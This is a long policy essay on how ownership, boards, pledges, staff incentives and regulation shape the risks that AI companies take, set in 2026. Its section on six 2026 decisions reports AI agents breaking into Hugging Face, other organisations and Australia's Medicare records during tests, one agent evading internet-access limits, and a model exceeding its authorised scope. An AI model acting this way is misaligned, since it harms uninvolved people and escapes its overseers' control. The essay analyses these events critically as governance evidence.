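The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, and those directors can replace Altman. This power does not depend on who owns the most shares. The Foundation received 26 percent of the company in the 2025 restructuring, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Microsoft owns 27 percent but does not appoint the board, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that a safety committee at OpenAI, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop a release.

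Like Altman, Bret Taylor is on both sides of this arrangement, since he chairs both the Foundation and the company's board. Before the restructuring, Taylor promised in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the mission of benefiting all of humanity would always guide safety decisions, so it matters a great deal who interprets that mission.

The company is a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider society as well as shareholders. But Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* explains that the board decides how to weigh those interests and what to report about the harm the company causes. The status allows directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't require it. It could also help a company avoid paying for harm, and Nottingham worries in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* that a developer could "plead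 mission to dodge liability".

This arrangement gives the final say to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, but doesn't change what OpenAI's executives and staff own. The Foundation also has a large financial stake. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation's $167 billion interest would shrink by about $1.7 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned to give away in 2026. Its directors would lose nothing personally, but they would have less money for medical research and the other causes they support.

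At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. It cannot directly dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so the trustees would need to find directors willing to dismiss him. Because the trustees have no financial interest in the company, a board that followed them might refuse a risk that the founders would accept.

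The Trust's independence has limits. Founders and employees, who gain when the share price rises, could together overrule it, if thezvi reads the rules correctly. Because the Trust has power over the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

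Anthropic's founders together keep 50.1 percent of the votes even if they own less of the company. But the other founders can remove a founder who has sold too many shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Founders therefore can't count on keeping a vote after selling all their shares, so everyone who shares control should still have money to lose.

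### Founders who give their wealth away

The Anthropic founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledge gives nobody a vote over what the company builds, so it can affect safety only by changing what the founders want.

Suppose a founder would gain 10, all of it money, if the project succeeded and lose 10 if it failed. If he doesn't care about the money he gives away, the pledge reduces his gain to 2, and his acceptable-risk threshold falls from 50 to 17 percent. If he values a donated dollar half as much as one he keeps, the threshold falls to 38 percent. If he values both equally, it stays at 50 percent.

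A pledge to give money away makes a founder more cautious only if he would rather have kept the money. If he cares deeply about charity, the pledge might make him less cautious. Another billion dollars would hardly change how someone so rich lives, but it could buy many malaria nets. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. People like that may have a stronger reason to want another billion than someone who would spend it on himself, but they would also have a strong reason to avoid a disaster that hurt the people they hoped to help.

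The founders could also fail to fulfill the pledge. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. That was only about 1.4 percent of their combined holding, but at $83 a share it raised $1.9 billion, or roughly $270 million each if they sold equal amounts. Some of that may be going to charity, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would not reduce whatever cash they keep.

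Anthropic has also promised money to the public. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reported that the company is putting 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which might make "direct distributions to specific populations". At the offer price the shares were worth $55 billion to $75 billion, or about $160 to $220 per American, depending on whether one counts shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. Payments like these would narrow the gap between founders and the public by making the public a little more willing to accept the risk, not by making the founders less willing.

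### A chief executive without shares

Altman is unusual in having almost no direct financial stake in OpenAI. Dina reported that he told *Vanity Fair* the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls". The arrangement is meant to make this easier to say, as it is for someone who owns no shares.

But Altman can gain from OpenAI's decisions in other ways. He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up in which he has owned shares since 2014, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. He stayed out of the formal decision, though his enthusiasm made some employees uneasy. If he had owned OpenAI shares instead, outsiders could at least have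 seen which decisions would benefit him.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a rough comparison. If a chief executive's own shares were the main cause of risk-taking, OpenAI should be noticeably more careful than Anthropic, whose chief executive owns roughly $20 billion of stock. Nothing the two companies did in 2026 shows such a difference. Two companies are far too few to prove anything, and Altman has other possible motives for taking risks, since he wants a legacy and works with colleagues who, unlike him, own shares. Still, the comparison fits poorly with any version of the argument that depends only on the chief executive's own shares.

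### Why staff and suppliers can undo the design

These structures protect the companies mainly from shareholders. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained in 2017 why a company with well-meaning shareholders might need that protection, and called the problem "amoral drift".

Suppose a company's shares are worth 100, and a bidder who plans to scrap its safety work offers 110. Stopping the plan is worth 50 to one shareholder, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her sale has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, refusing means giving up a certain gain of 10 for a benefit worth 0.05 on average. She sells, and so do thousands of others like her. A board that expects this may scrap the safety work first, to keep the share price too high for a bidder.

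Giving control of an AI company to its founders or a charity prevents a takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues that the greater threat comes from employees and suppliers of computing power, which it calls "superstakeholders". AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and their computing suppliers are also large investors. These groups can influence a company without votes because it cannot operate without engineers and computers.

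The evidence for this is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The non-profit's board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he was back five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, and that two of the three remaining directors who had fired him resigned. The crisis had threatened the staff's valuable equity.

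This is strong evidence that a board can have a legal power it is unable to use, but weaker evidence that financial interests overrode safety concerns. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" and did not accuse him of releasing a dangerous system. Some employees may have supported him because they liked him or thought the directors had explained themselves badly.

Anthropic's Trust has not faced a comparable fight. If it did, Amazon and Google could pressure the company as its suppliers, even with few or no votes. Thousands of employees with newly valuable shares would also have a reason to object.

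### Six decisions from 2026

If the exposure argument is right, a company will hold back when doing so does it little harm, or when carrying on would harm it more, regardless of what the public stands to lose. If executives act from conscience, they should hold back even when no outsider would find out. If they have changed their minds about the danger, they should hold back in response to new evidence, whether or not it is public. The table lists the main decisions that can be used to test these explanations.

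| Month | Company | Decision | Harm to outsiders beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate | None that prompted it |
| August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in training models for release | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Announced a halt to outside hacking tests and a pause in riskier training | Break-ins at three organisations |
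| September | OpenAI | Paused most work on its most capable models | Agents had probed American government sites |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None; internal tests revealed the problem |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed training its next flagship model | None, according to Amodei |

Anthropic's February decision was the clearest step away from restraint. Under its earlier policy, the company had promised to stop development if it could not make a model safe enough. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The exposure argument predicts that a company will drop a promise as keeping it becomes more burdensome. But competition better explains the exception for a close race. In the race model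 of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can likewise take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead. Someone who believed that Anthropic was the safest developer would have made the same change, so the decision does not show whether the company acted from greed or good intentions.

OpenAI's August pauses are just as hard to interpret. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to its incident report. The company later paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

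A company would be expected to pause after an accident this public, whether it acted out of conscience, in response to new evidence or out of self-interest. Both companies resumed work once they had put new safeguards in place, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). That suggests they wanted to fix a problem, though fixing it was also the quickest way to reassure customers and regulators.

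Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported. A month later it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Halting the tests made another break-in less likely, but it could leave the company knowing less about what its models can do. It cost little because tests bring in no revenue, while the pause in training probably cost more.

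OpenAI's September pause was much broader. After an agent got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would stop all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could probably have announced a narrower pause. But it was also facing investigations by then, and a third embarrassing incident might have harmed it more than the lost work.

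OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI did not release the model in October as planned because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. No outsider had been harmed, and customers would not have known about the test results. Self-interest could also explain the decision, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, especially for businesses that give it access to their own systems. Since safety and profit both favoured holding the model back, the decision does not show which OpenAI would choose if they conflicted.

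Anthropic's November delay did not follow an incident, and the company had already dropped the policy that might once have required it. Of the six cases, it is therefore the best evidence that a company acted from conscience. But the delay was short, and Amodei announced it while asking for rules that would bind his rivals.

Some companies restrain themselves by never releasing certain products widely. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful for cybersecurity, and has chosen not to build image or video generators. A company that has no image generator cannot supply the tool for making intimate images of people without their consent. Anthropic says it wants to reserve computing power for research and safety. But computing power is scarce, and Anthropic may simply earn more by using it to write software for businesses.

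### The Medicare breach and the price of silence

OpenAI's models also broke into records in Australia's Medicare database and tried to enter the databases of at least three other government agencies. The people whose health system was affected had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government immediately. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated in public testimony that Australia would probably never have found out without being told, according to *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* in The Western Journal. The Western Journal is a partisan American outlet, and its article relied on a report in The Atlantic.

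The exposure argument would predict this delay, since silence protects the company while the victims remain unaware of the danger. A company acting on conscience would have warned them at once. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI needed time to work out what its models had done. The length of the delay matters a great deal, but The Western Journal gives no dates. A few days to check logs would be reasonable, while several months would be hard to excuse unless OpenAI discovered the breach only late in that period.

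Kwon's testimony also counts slightly in the company's favour, because OpenAI eventually disclosed something it could perhaps have hidden. But a company can also disclose out of self-interest. Suppose that admitting the breach would cost OpenAI $100 million, while being caught hiding it would cost $1 billion. Admitting it is then cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is above 10 percent, and that chance grows with every employee who knows. If only three people knew and all of them had unvested shares, hiding it might look cheaper.

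OpenAI says it is working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If the policy set a fixed deadline, executives would have less choice over when to disclose an incident. In the same article, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Auditors might find a breach before the company had decided whether to disclose it.

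### Preparing for a backlash

Concern for its reputation can restrain a company even when its leaders' conscience does not, provided that people punish it for causing harm. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue, The Straits Times reported. SpaceX warned buyers of its shares that governments might restrict AI if people came to see it as too disruptive, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026). But Meta agreed to pay years after the first complaints, and a chief executive who expects to leave or sell before such a cost arrives may not worry much about it.

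In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprinted the article. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it runs exercises on many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

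This is good evidence that the companies expect a disaster to hurt them. Whether that expectation makes them more careful depends on how they prepare. According to Axios, their planning focuses on educating members of Congress so that they can shape the laws that follow a disaster. In the exposure formula, this has the same effect as a founder's shelter. If a company would lose 10 after a disaster and good relations with Congress would save it 4, its loss falls to 6. With a gain of 10, its acceptable-risk threshold rises from 50 to 63 percent, while the public's loss stays the same. Educating Congress might also lead to a better law, which would benefit everyone.

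Donations can have a similar effect. Technology companies that had given heavily to Donald Trump were hurrying to fund Democratic candidates before the November elections, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Common Dreams. Democrats then won heavily, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) wrote that AI had arguably contributed to the result. Investors seemed unworried about two weeks later, when Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had first proposed and they ended their first day 17 percent higher.

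Executives also face physical danger. In April 2026, police arrested a man for allegedly throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Court documents described plans to harm other AI executives, board members and investors, according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026). Attacks like this increase the personal risk to well-known executives but do little to encourage safety. An attacker who hates the whole industry will not spare an executive for delaying a release, so executives have more reason to hire guards than to slow down.

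### What staff can do, and what it costs them

Employees may be a better check on AI companies than the public, because they see the risks earlier and are hard to replace. Nottingham guesses that fewer than 100 people have the skills to lead research on superintelligence, and that many of them care about more than money. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor. In February 2026, one researcher left Anthropic and another left OpenAI in the same week, the latter citing ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

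Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted the most attention. He had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, according to The Washington Times (2026). He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that executives express more fear in private than in public. His financial stake did not keep him at Anthropic. He left before his shares had vested, NDTV reported, and about ten weeks before the company's stock began trading.

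According to The Peak, a former Anthropic employee wrote that the company understands the danger but thinks it must "get there first" because no one else will act responsibly. If he is right that this belief, rather than greed, drives the company, higher damages or smaller shareholdings would do little to slow it down.

Coxon's resignation made it politically harder to continue AI projects, though it did not stop any. By the following afternoon, Axios reported, Senator Chris Murphy was describing a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for an AI kill switch. But when someone resigns, the colleagues who stay are likely to be less worried, and management hears less dissent.

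Employees who leave a company lose their unvested shares. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. OpenAI abandoned the terms after the report. Under those terms, someone in Coxon's position could have given up his unvested shares and still had to choose between keeping his vested shares and warning the public.

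Most Anthropic staff cannot sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, although the company let them sell up to 10 percent from the first day, according to The Tech Portal. This restriction discourages resignation less than vesting does, because employees who resign keep the shares they already own. But employees who criticise the company before they can sell may lower the value of their own shares. If money has been keeping worried employees quiet, more of them should speak out or leave once they can sell. Some will leave because they can afford to, so the reasons employees give for leaving will be more informative than the number who leave.

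## From unequal exposure to outside regulation

An employee who resigns can warn the public about an AI system but cannot forbid its release, as a government can. The last step in the argument concerns whether a government should. It goes from (5), that companies take more risk than the public would accept, to (6), that rules from outside the companies are justified.

People argue from unequal exposure to outside regulation for two reasons. The efficiency argument is that companies ignore other people's losses and therefore take too much risk, so regulation would produce better results. The consent argument is that nobody should impose a grave risk on people who had no say in it, even if the expected result is good. The two arguments can support the same law, but they sometimes support different ones.

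### Too much risk, and risk without a say

Suppose a project affects 100 people. If it succeeds, 90 of them gain 3 each and the other ten gain nothing. It has a 5 percent chance of failing, in which case everyone loses 10. The group can expect to gain 256.5 and lose 50, so a social planner would go ahead. But each of the ten, who were not consulted, can expect to lose 0.5.

The efficiency argument gives no reason to stop this project. A Pigouvian tax equal to the full expected loss of 50 would not stop it either, because the winners could easily afford it. On the consent argument, a tax is not enough, because it lets a company buy the right to endanger people who might have refused. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a similar distinction in 1972 between rules that let someone take a thing if they pay for it and rules that require the owner's agreement.

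The two arguments can also conflict in the opposite way. If a project has a 20 percent risk of failure, and each citizen would gain 1 from success and lose 10 from failure, each would lose 1.2 on average. If they all understood this and voted for the project anyway, it would be acceptable under the consent argument but not under the efficiency argument.

| Rule | Efficiency argument | Consent argument |
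|---|---|---|
| Tax equal to the expected harm | Enough | Not enough, because the company still decides |
| Approval by an elected government | Useful only if officials decide better than a taxed company would | Necessary for grave risks |
| Publishing test results | Useful if it changes what companies, customers or courts do | Necessary, because nobody can agree to a risk they don't know about |
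| Paying the people who expect to lose | Makes no difference to the total | May win their agreement |

Taken literally, the consent argument would let one person veto almost anything, including driving, which puts pedestrians at risk. So its supporters have to say which risks are serious enough to need consent, and accept a majority vote instead of unanimity. The ten people in the example would lose that vote 90 to 10. For a risk to all of humanity, even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96 percent of the people affected.

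Julie Guirado, who directs the Center for Humane Technology, comes close to the consent argument in an article for Persuasion (2026). Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system. It judged the model too dangerous to release, picked partners such as Amazon and JPMorgan Chase to help fix the flaws, and then informed the public. Guirado objects that no independent body had evaluated the model and no regulator had advance notice. Her objection would be fair even if Anthropic had made every decision well. But she asks for outside testing, public reporting, whistleblower protection and legal liability. These would inform people about a risk and compensate them for harm, but wouldn't let them refuse the risk.

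### Companies ignore benefits too

An externality can be a benefit, and new technologies have usually brought large ones. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI is similar, a company's share of the gain may be smaller than its share of the loss, in which case the company will be too cautious.

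Suppose that a successful system is worth $50 trillion to society, of which its developer keeps 2.2 percent, or $1.1 trillion. A failure does $10 trillion of harm and destroys the developer, which is worth $1 trillion. The developer's acceptable-risk threshold is 1.1 / 2.1, or 52 percent, while society's is 50 / 60, or 83 percent. Because the developer already accepts less risk than society would, a regulator who made it more careful would make matters worse.

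Extinction reverses the result, because a loss of $80,000 trillion, the earlier figure for everyone's death, lowers society's threshold to 0.06 percent. The company's threshold stays at 52 percent, or 49 percent if seven founders each value their own life at $20 billion. **With these numbers, the efficiency argument supports making the company more careful only if the harm could exceed about $45 trillion.**

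The real cut-off could be much lower, because the example leaves out competitors. If a competitor would have launched a similar system six months later, the first company brings society only six months of extra benefits, yet it may collect most of the profit. Its profit could then be far more than 2.2 percent of the benefit it adds. The consent argument doesn't depend on this calculation.

### When regulation works better than lawsuits

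A government that wants companies to take into account the harm they cause can regulate them before harm occurs or let victims sue them afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment should generally be subject to direct regulation.

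AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do. Their engineers see the test results and know what each precaution costs, whereas a regulator might require the wrong one. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. But the companies' advantage is smaller than a car maker's because, as a column in The National points out, AI engineers cannot always explain why a capability has appeared or predict how a system will behave. Governments also know things that companies do not, such as which weaknesses in the power grid a foreign army has been probing.

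Developers' limited ability to pay favours regulation, because a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any of them could pay for. Their chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours it, because victims cannot sue over harm that they cannot trace or that a company has kept secret.

Lawsuits cost nothing until someone sues, while inspectors need salaries every year. This favours lawsuits for the many thousands of businesses that put AI into ordinary products. But only a few companies build frontier models, so inspecting them would cost far less. Twenty inspectors at each of ten companies, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $100 million a year. They would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand.

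*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) argues that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because each falls short alone. The regulator knows too little, and companies may not be sued or may be unable to pay. When the two are combined, the regulator sets a modest minimum, and liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more.

### What audits and disclosure add

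Audits can make up for what regulators don't know. Suppose the same safety work would cost two developers $2 billion each. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from the first developer's system, which is dangerous, but only $1 billion from the second's. The table shows the net benefit to society, before subtracting the cost of any audit.

| Policy | Each developer has $50 billion to lose | Each developer has $1 trillion to lose |
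|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0 | $3 billion |
| Both must do the work | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Audits show which one must do it | $3 billion | $3 billion |

A regulator that cannot tell the developers apart wastes $1 billion on the safer one. An audit that can tell them apart is therefore worth up to $1 billion when the developers are small. It adds nothing when they are large, because liability already leads the riskier one to do the safety work.

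Disclosure also makes lawsuits more effective. When victims had only a one-in-four chance of proving their case, even a trillion-dollar company had too little reason to do the $2 billion of safety work. If published test results and incident reports raised that chance to one in two, the work would save the company an expected $2.5 billion in damages, so the company would do it without any new fine.

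All of this assumes that auditors are honest, but an auditor whom a company chooses and pays risks losing the client by writing a harsh report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than smoke, so audits of AI companies would be harder to check.

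### Officials have stakes of their own

Regulation gives officials part of the decision, and their exposure may differ from the public's as much as a founder's does. Suppose an official gains nothing when a system she approved works well but would lose 10 if it failed. Her threshold is 0 / 10, or zero, so she would block any system that might fail, whereas the unprotected citizen would accept up to a 9 percent chance of failure. A colleague who hopes for a job at the company, and has 5 to gain and 5 to lose, has the same 50 percent threshold as the founder.

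*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia shares linked to the family of Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, influenced his decisions. They have not established that the shares did. President Trump personally pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in November.

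The four leaders of Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, are Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Scott Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. A former job does not prove bias, and someone who has never worked in the industry may know too little to supervise it.

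A biased or mistaken official can still be useful as a second check. In the earlier example of five honest developers, the chance that at least one would launch a harmful project was 58 percent. If a regulator who was as likely to make a mistake as each developer also had to approve the launch, the chance would fall to about 9 percent. But the regulator would block 16 percent of projects that were as beneficial as this one is harmful. The check would be much weaker if the regulator relied on the developers' own tests, because the regulator would then tend to make the same mistakes as the developers.

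Voters can remove politicians, and governments can require officials to publish their reasons and sell their shares. The public has no comparable power over the founders of Anthropic. According to the consent argument, this difference matters even if officials are no wiser than founders.

### Whether large companies would write the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. A large company might want strict rules because it can afford them more easily than smaller competitors can. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company earning $60 billion and 40 percent for one earning $50 million. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, similarly said that conflicting state laws would be especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate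 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same limit and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. A start-up below these limits would have no compliance costs, though it would face them if it grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

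Companies might also accept rules in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute suggests in RedState that this is why AI leaders ask for regulation, and points out that Congress gave vaccine makers similar protection. He admits there is "scant evidence" of such a plan, but at least one bill has proposed a similar exchange. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in court. This would lower a founder's H, so certification would have to reduce the risk enough to make up for the weaker incentive.

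An industry can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak. According to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026), Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. A separate task force at the Justice Department will coordinate AI prosecutions and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Staff who do both jobs may find it awkward to prosecute a leading American developer.

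### What each side spent on politics

Unequal exposure affects politics as well as engineering. Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion. If a safety law lowered its value by 1 percent, he would lose nearly $300 million, so a $25 million donation would pay for itself if it cut the law's chance of passing by more than about 8 percentage points. A citizen who would gain $1,000 from the same law has no reason to give even $100, because a donation that small could not change the odds by 10 points. Millions of citizens together may have more at stake than Brockman, but each would rather the others paid.

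Brockman is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). His reasons may have nothing to do with his shares. The table combines figures from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026).

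| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Money raised | About $125 million | About $80 million |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (about half) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

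This money includes millions that Anthropic gave to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend them on elections. Amodei, however, personally gave $1 million to the network. Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Their spending achieved little. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost in June, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, and on the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not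 working.

Anthropic's spending is hard to explain by exposure alone, because the money supported rules that would bind the company itself. Anthropic may have hoped the rules would hurt its rivals more, or it may have wanted them for safety. Either way, the industry was not united behind one plan to capture the regulators.

Opponents of regulation had more success outside elections. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, and the bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 AI law. In May the governor signed a replacement that the privacy group EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends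 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Lobbying failed in Connecticut, where the governor signed a broad AI law that the industry group CCIA had asked him to veto.

### What delay would cost the public

Stricter rules could delay cures and economic growth, and much of that loss would fall on people who own no AI shares. If AI would eventually halve the world's 170,000 daily deaths, a 90-day delay would lead to roughly 7.7 million more deaths. That is about 0.1 percent of the world's population, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

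Whether it would do so depends on how large the risk is. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, 90 days of it would remove about 2.6 percent of the risk. The delay would then be worthwhile if the risk started above roughly 4 percent, but not if it started at 2 percent, unless the rules also improved the research or prevented smaller disasters. The calculation probably overstates the harm of waiting, since new medicines still need trials and a pause in training the largest models would not stop researchers from using existing ones.

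Delay would also reduce economic output. If AI raised American growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, starting 90 days late would leave the economy about 0.25 percent smaller from then on, or about $75 billion a year at today's size. By Jones's estimate, Americans would pay $3.4 trillion to remove a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk, and the lost output would take decades to reach that total. But if AI raised growth to 10 percent, the loss would be around $600 billion a year, and the total would pass $3.4 trillion within six years.

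CCIA estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also counts only money for the government, so it leaves out any harm that the state laws might prevent.

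The consent argument does not settle the question of delay either. A cancer patient who might have lived if AI had arrived sooner never agreed to the delay. Someone who thinks imposing a risk is worse than withholding a benefit would still favour caution, but many people reject that distinction when lives are at stake.

### Whether another country would take the lead

A rule that slows American companies might let Chinese ones overtake them. The public would then face a dangerous system anyway, and might have even less say over it. The risk depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. A 90-day wait would use up a third of a nine-month lead and all of a two-month one. Publishing a safety plan or reporting a break-in would hardly slow a company, so the objection is much weaker against disclosure and audits than against a pause.

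Governments can also protect a lead by slowing their rivals. The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China, but Lau and colleagues reported that by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of the model involved. A government that approves such sales has a weak case for claiming that a few weeks of safety testing would end America's lead.

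American states face a smaller version of the same problem, since a law in one state may only push development into another. At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, said Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave issues like fraud and children's safety to the states. He opposed a proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

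### What current laws add to a company's losses

Fines can make a company careful before anyone is hurt, but most existing ones are tiny. The table compares them with a hypothetical developer's annual revenue of $60 billion.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($1.8 billion) |
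| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 0.005% |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | 0% |

The developer would earn back California's $1 million in about nine minutes and the European fine in 11 days. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum European fine would be $10.5 billion.

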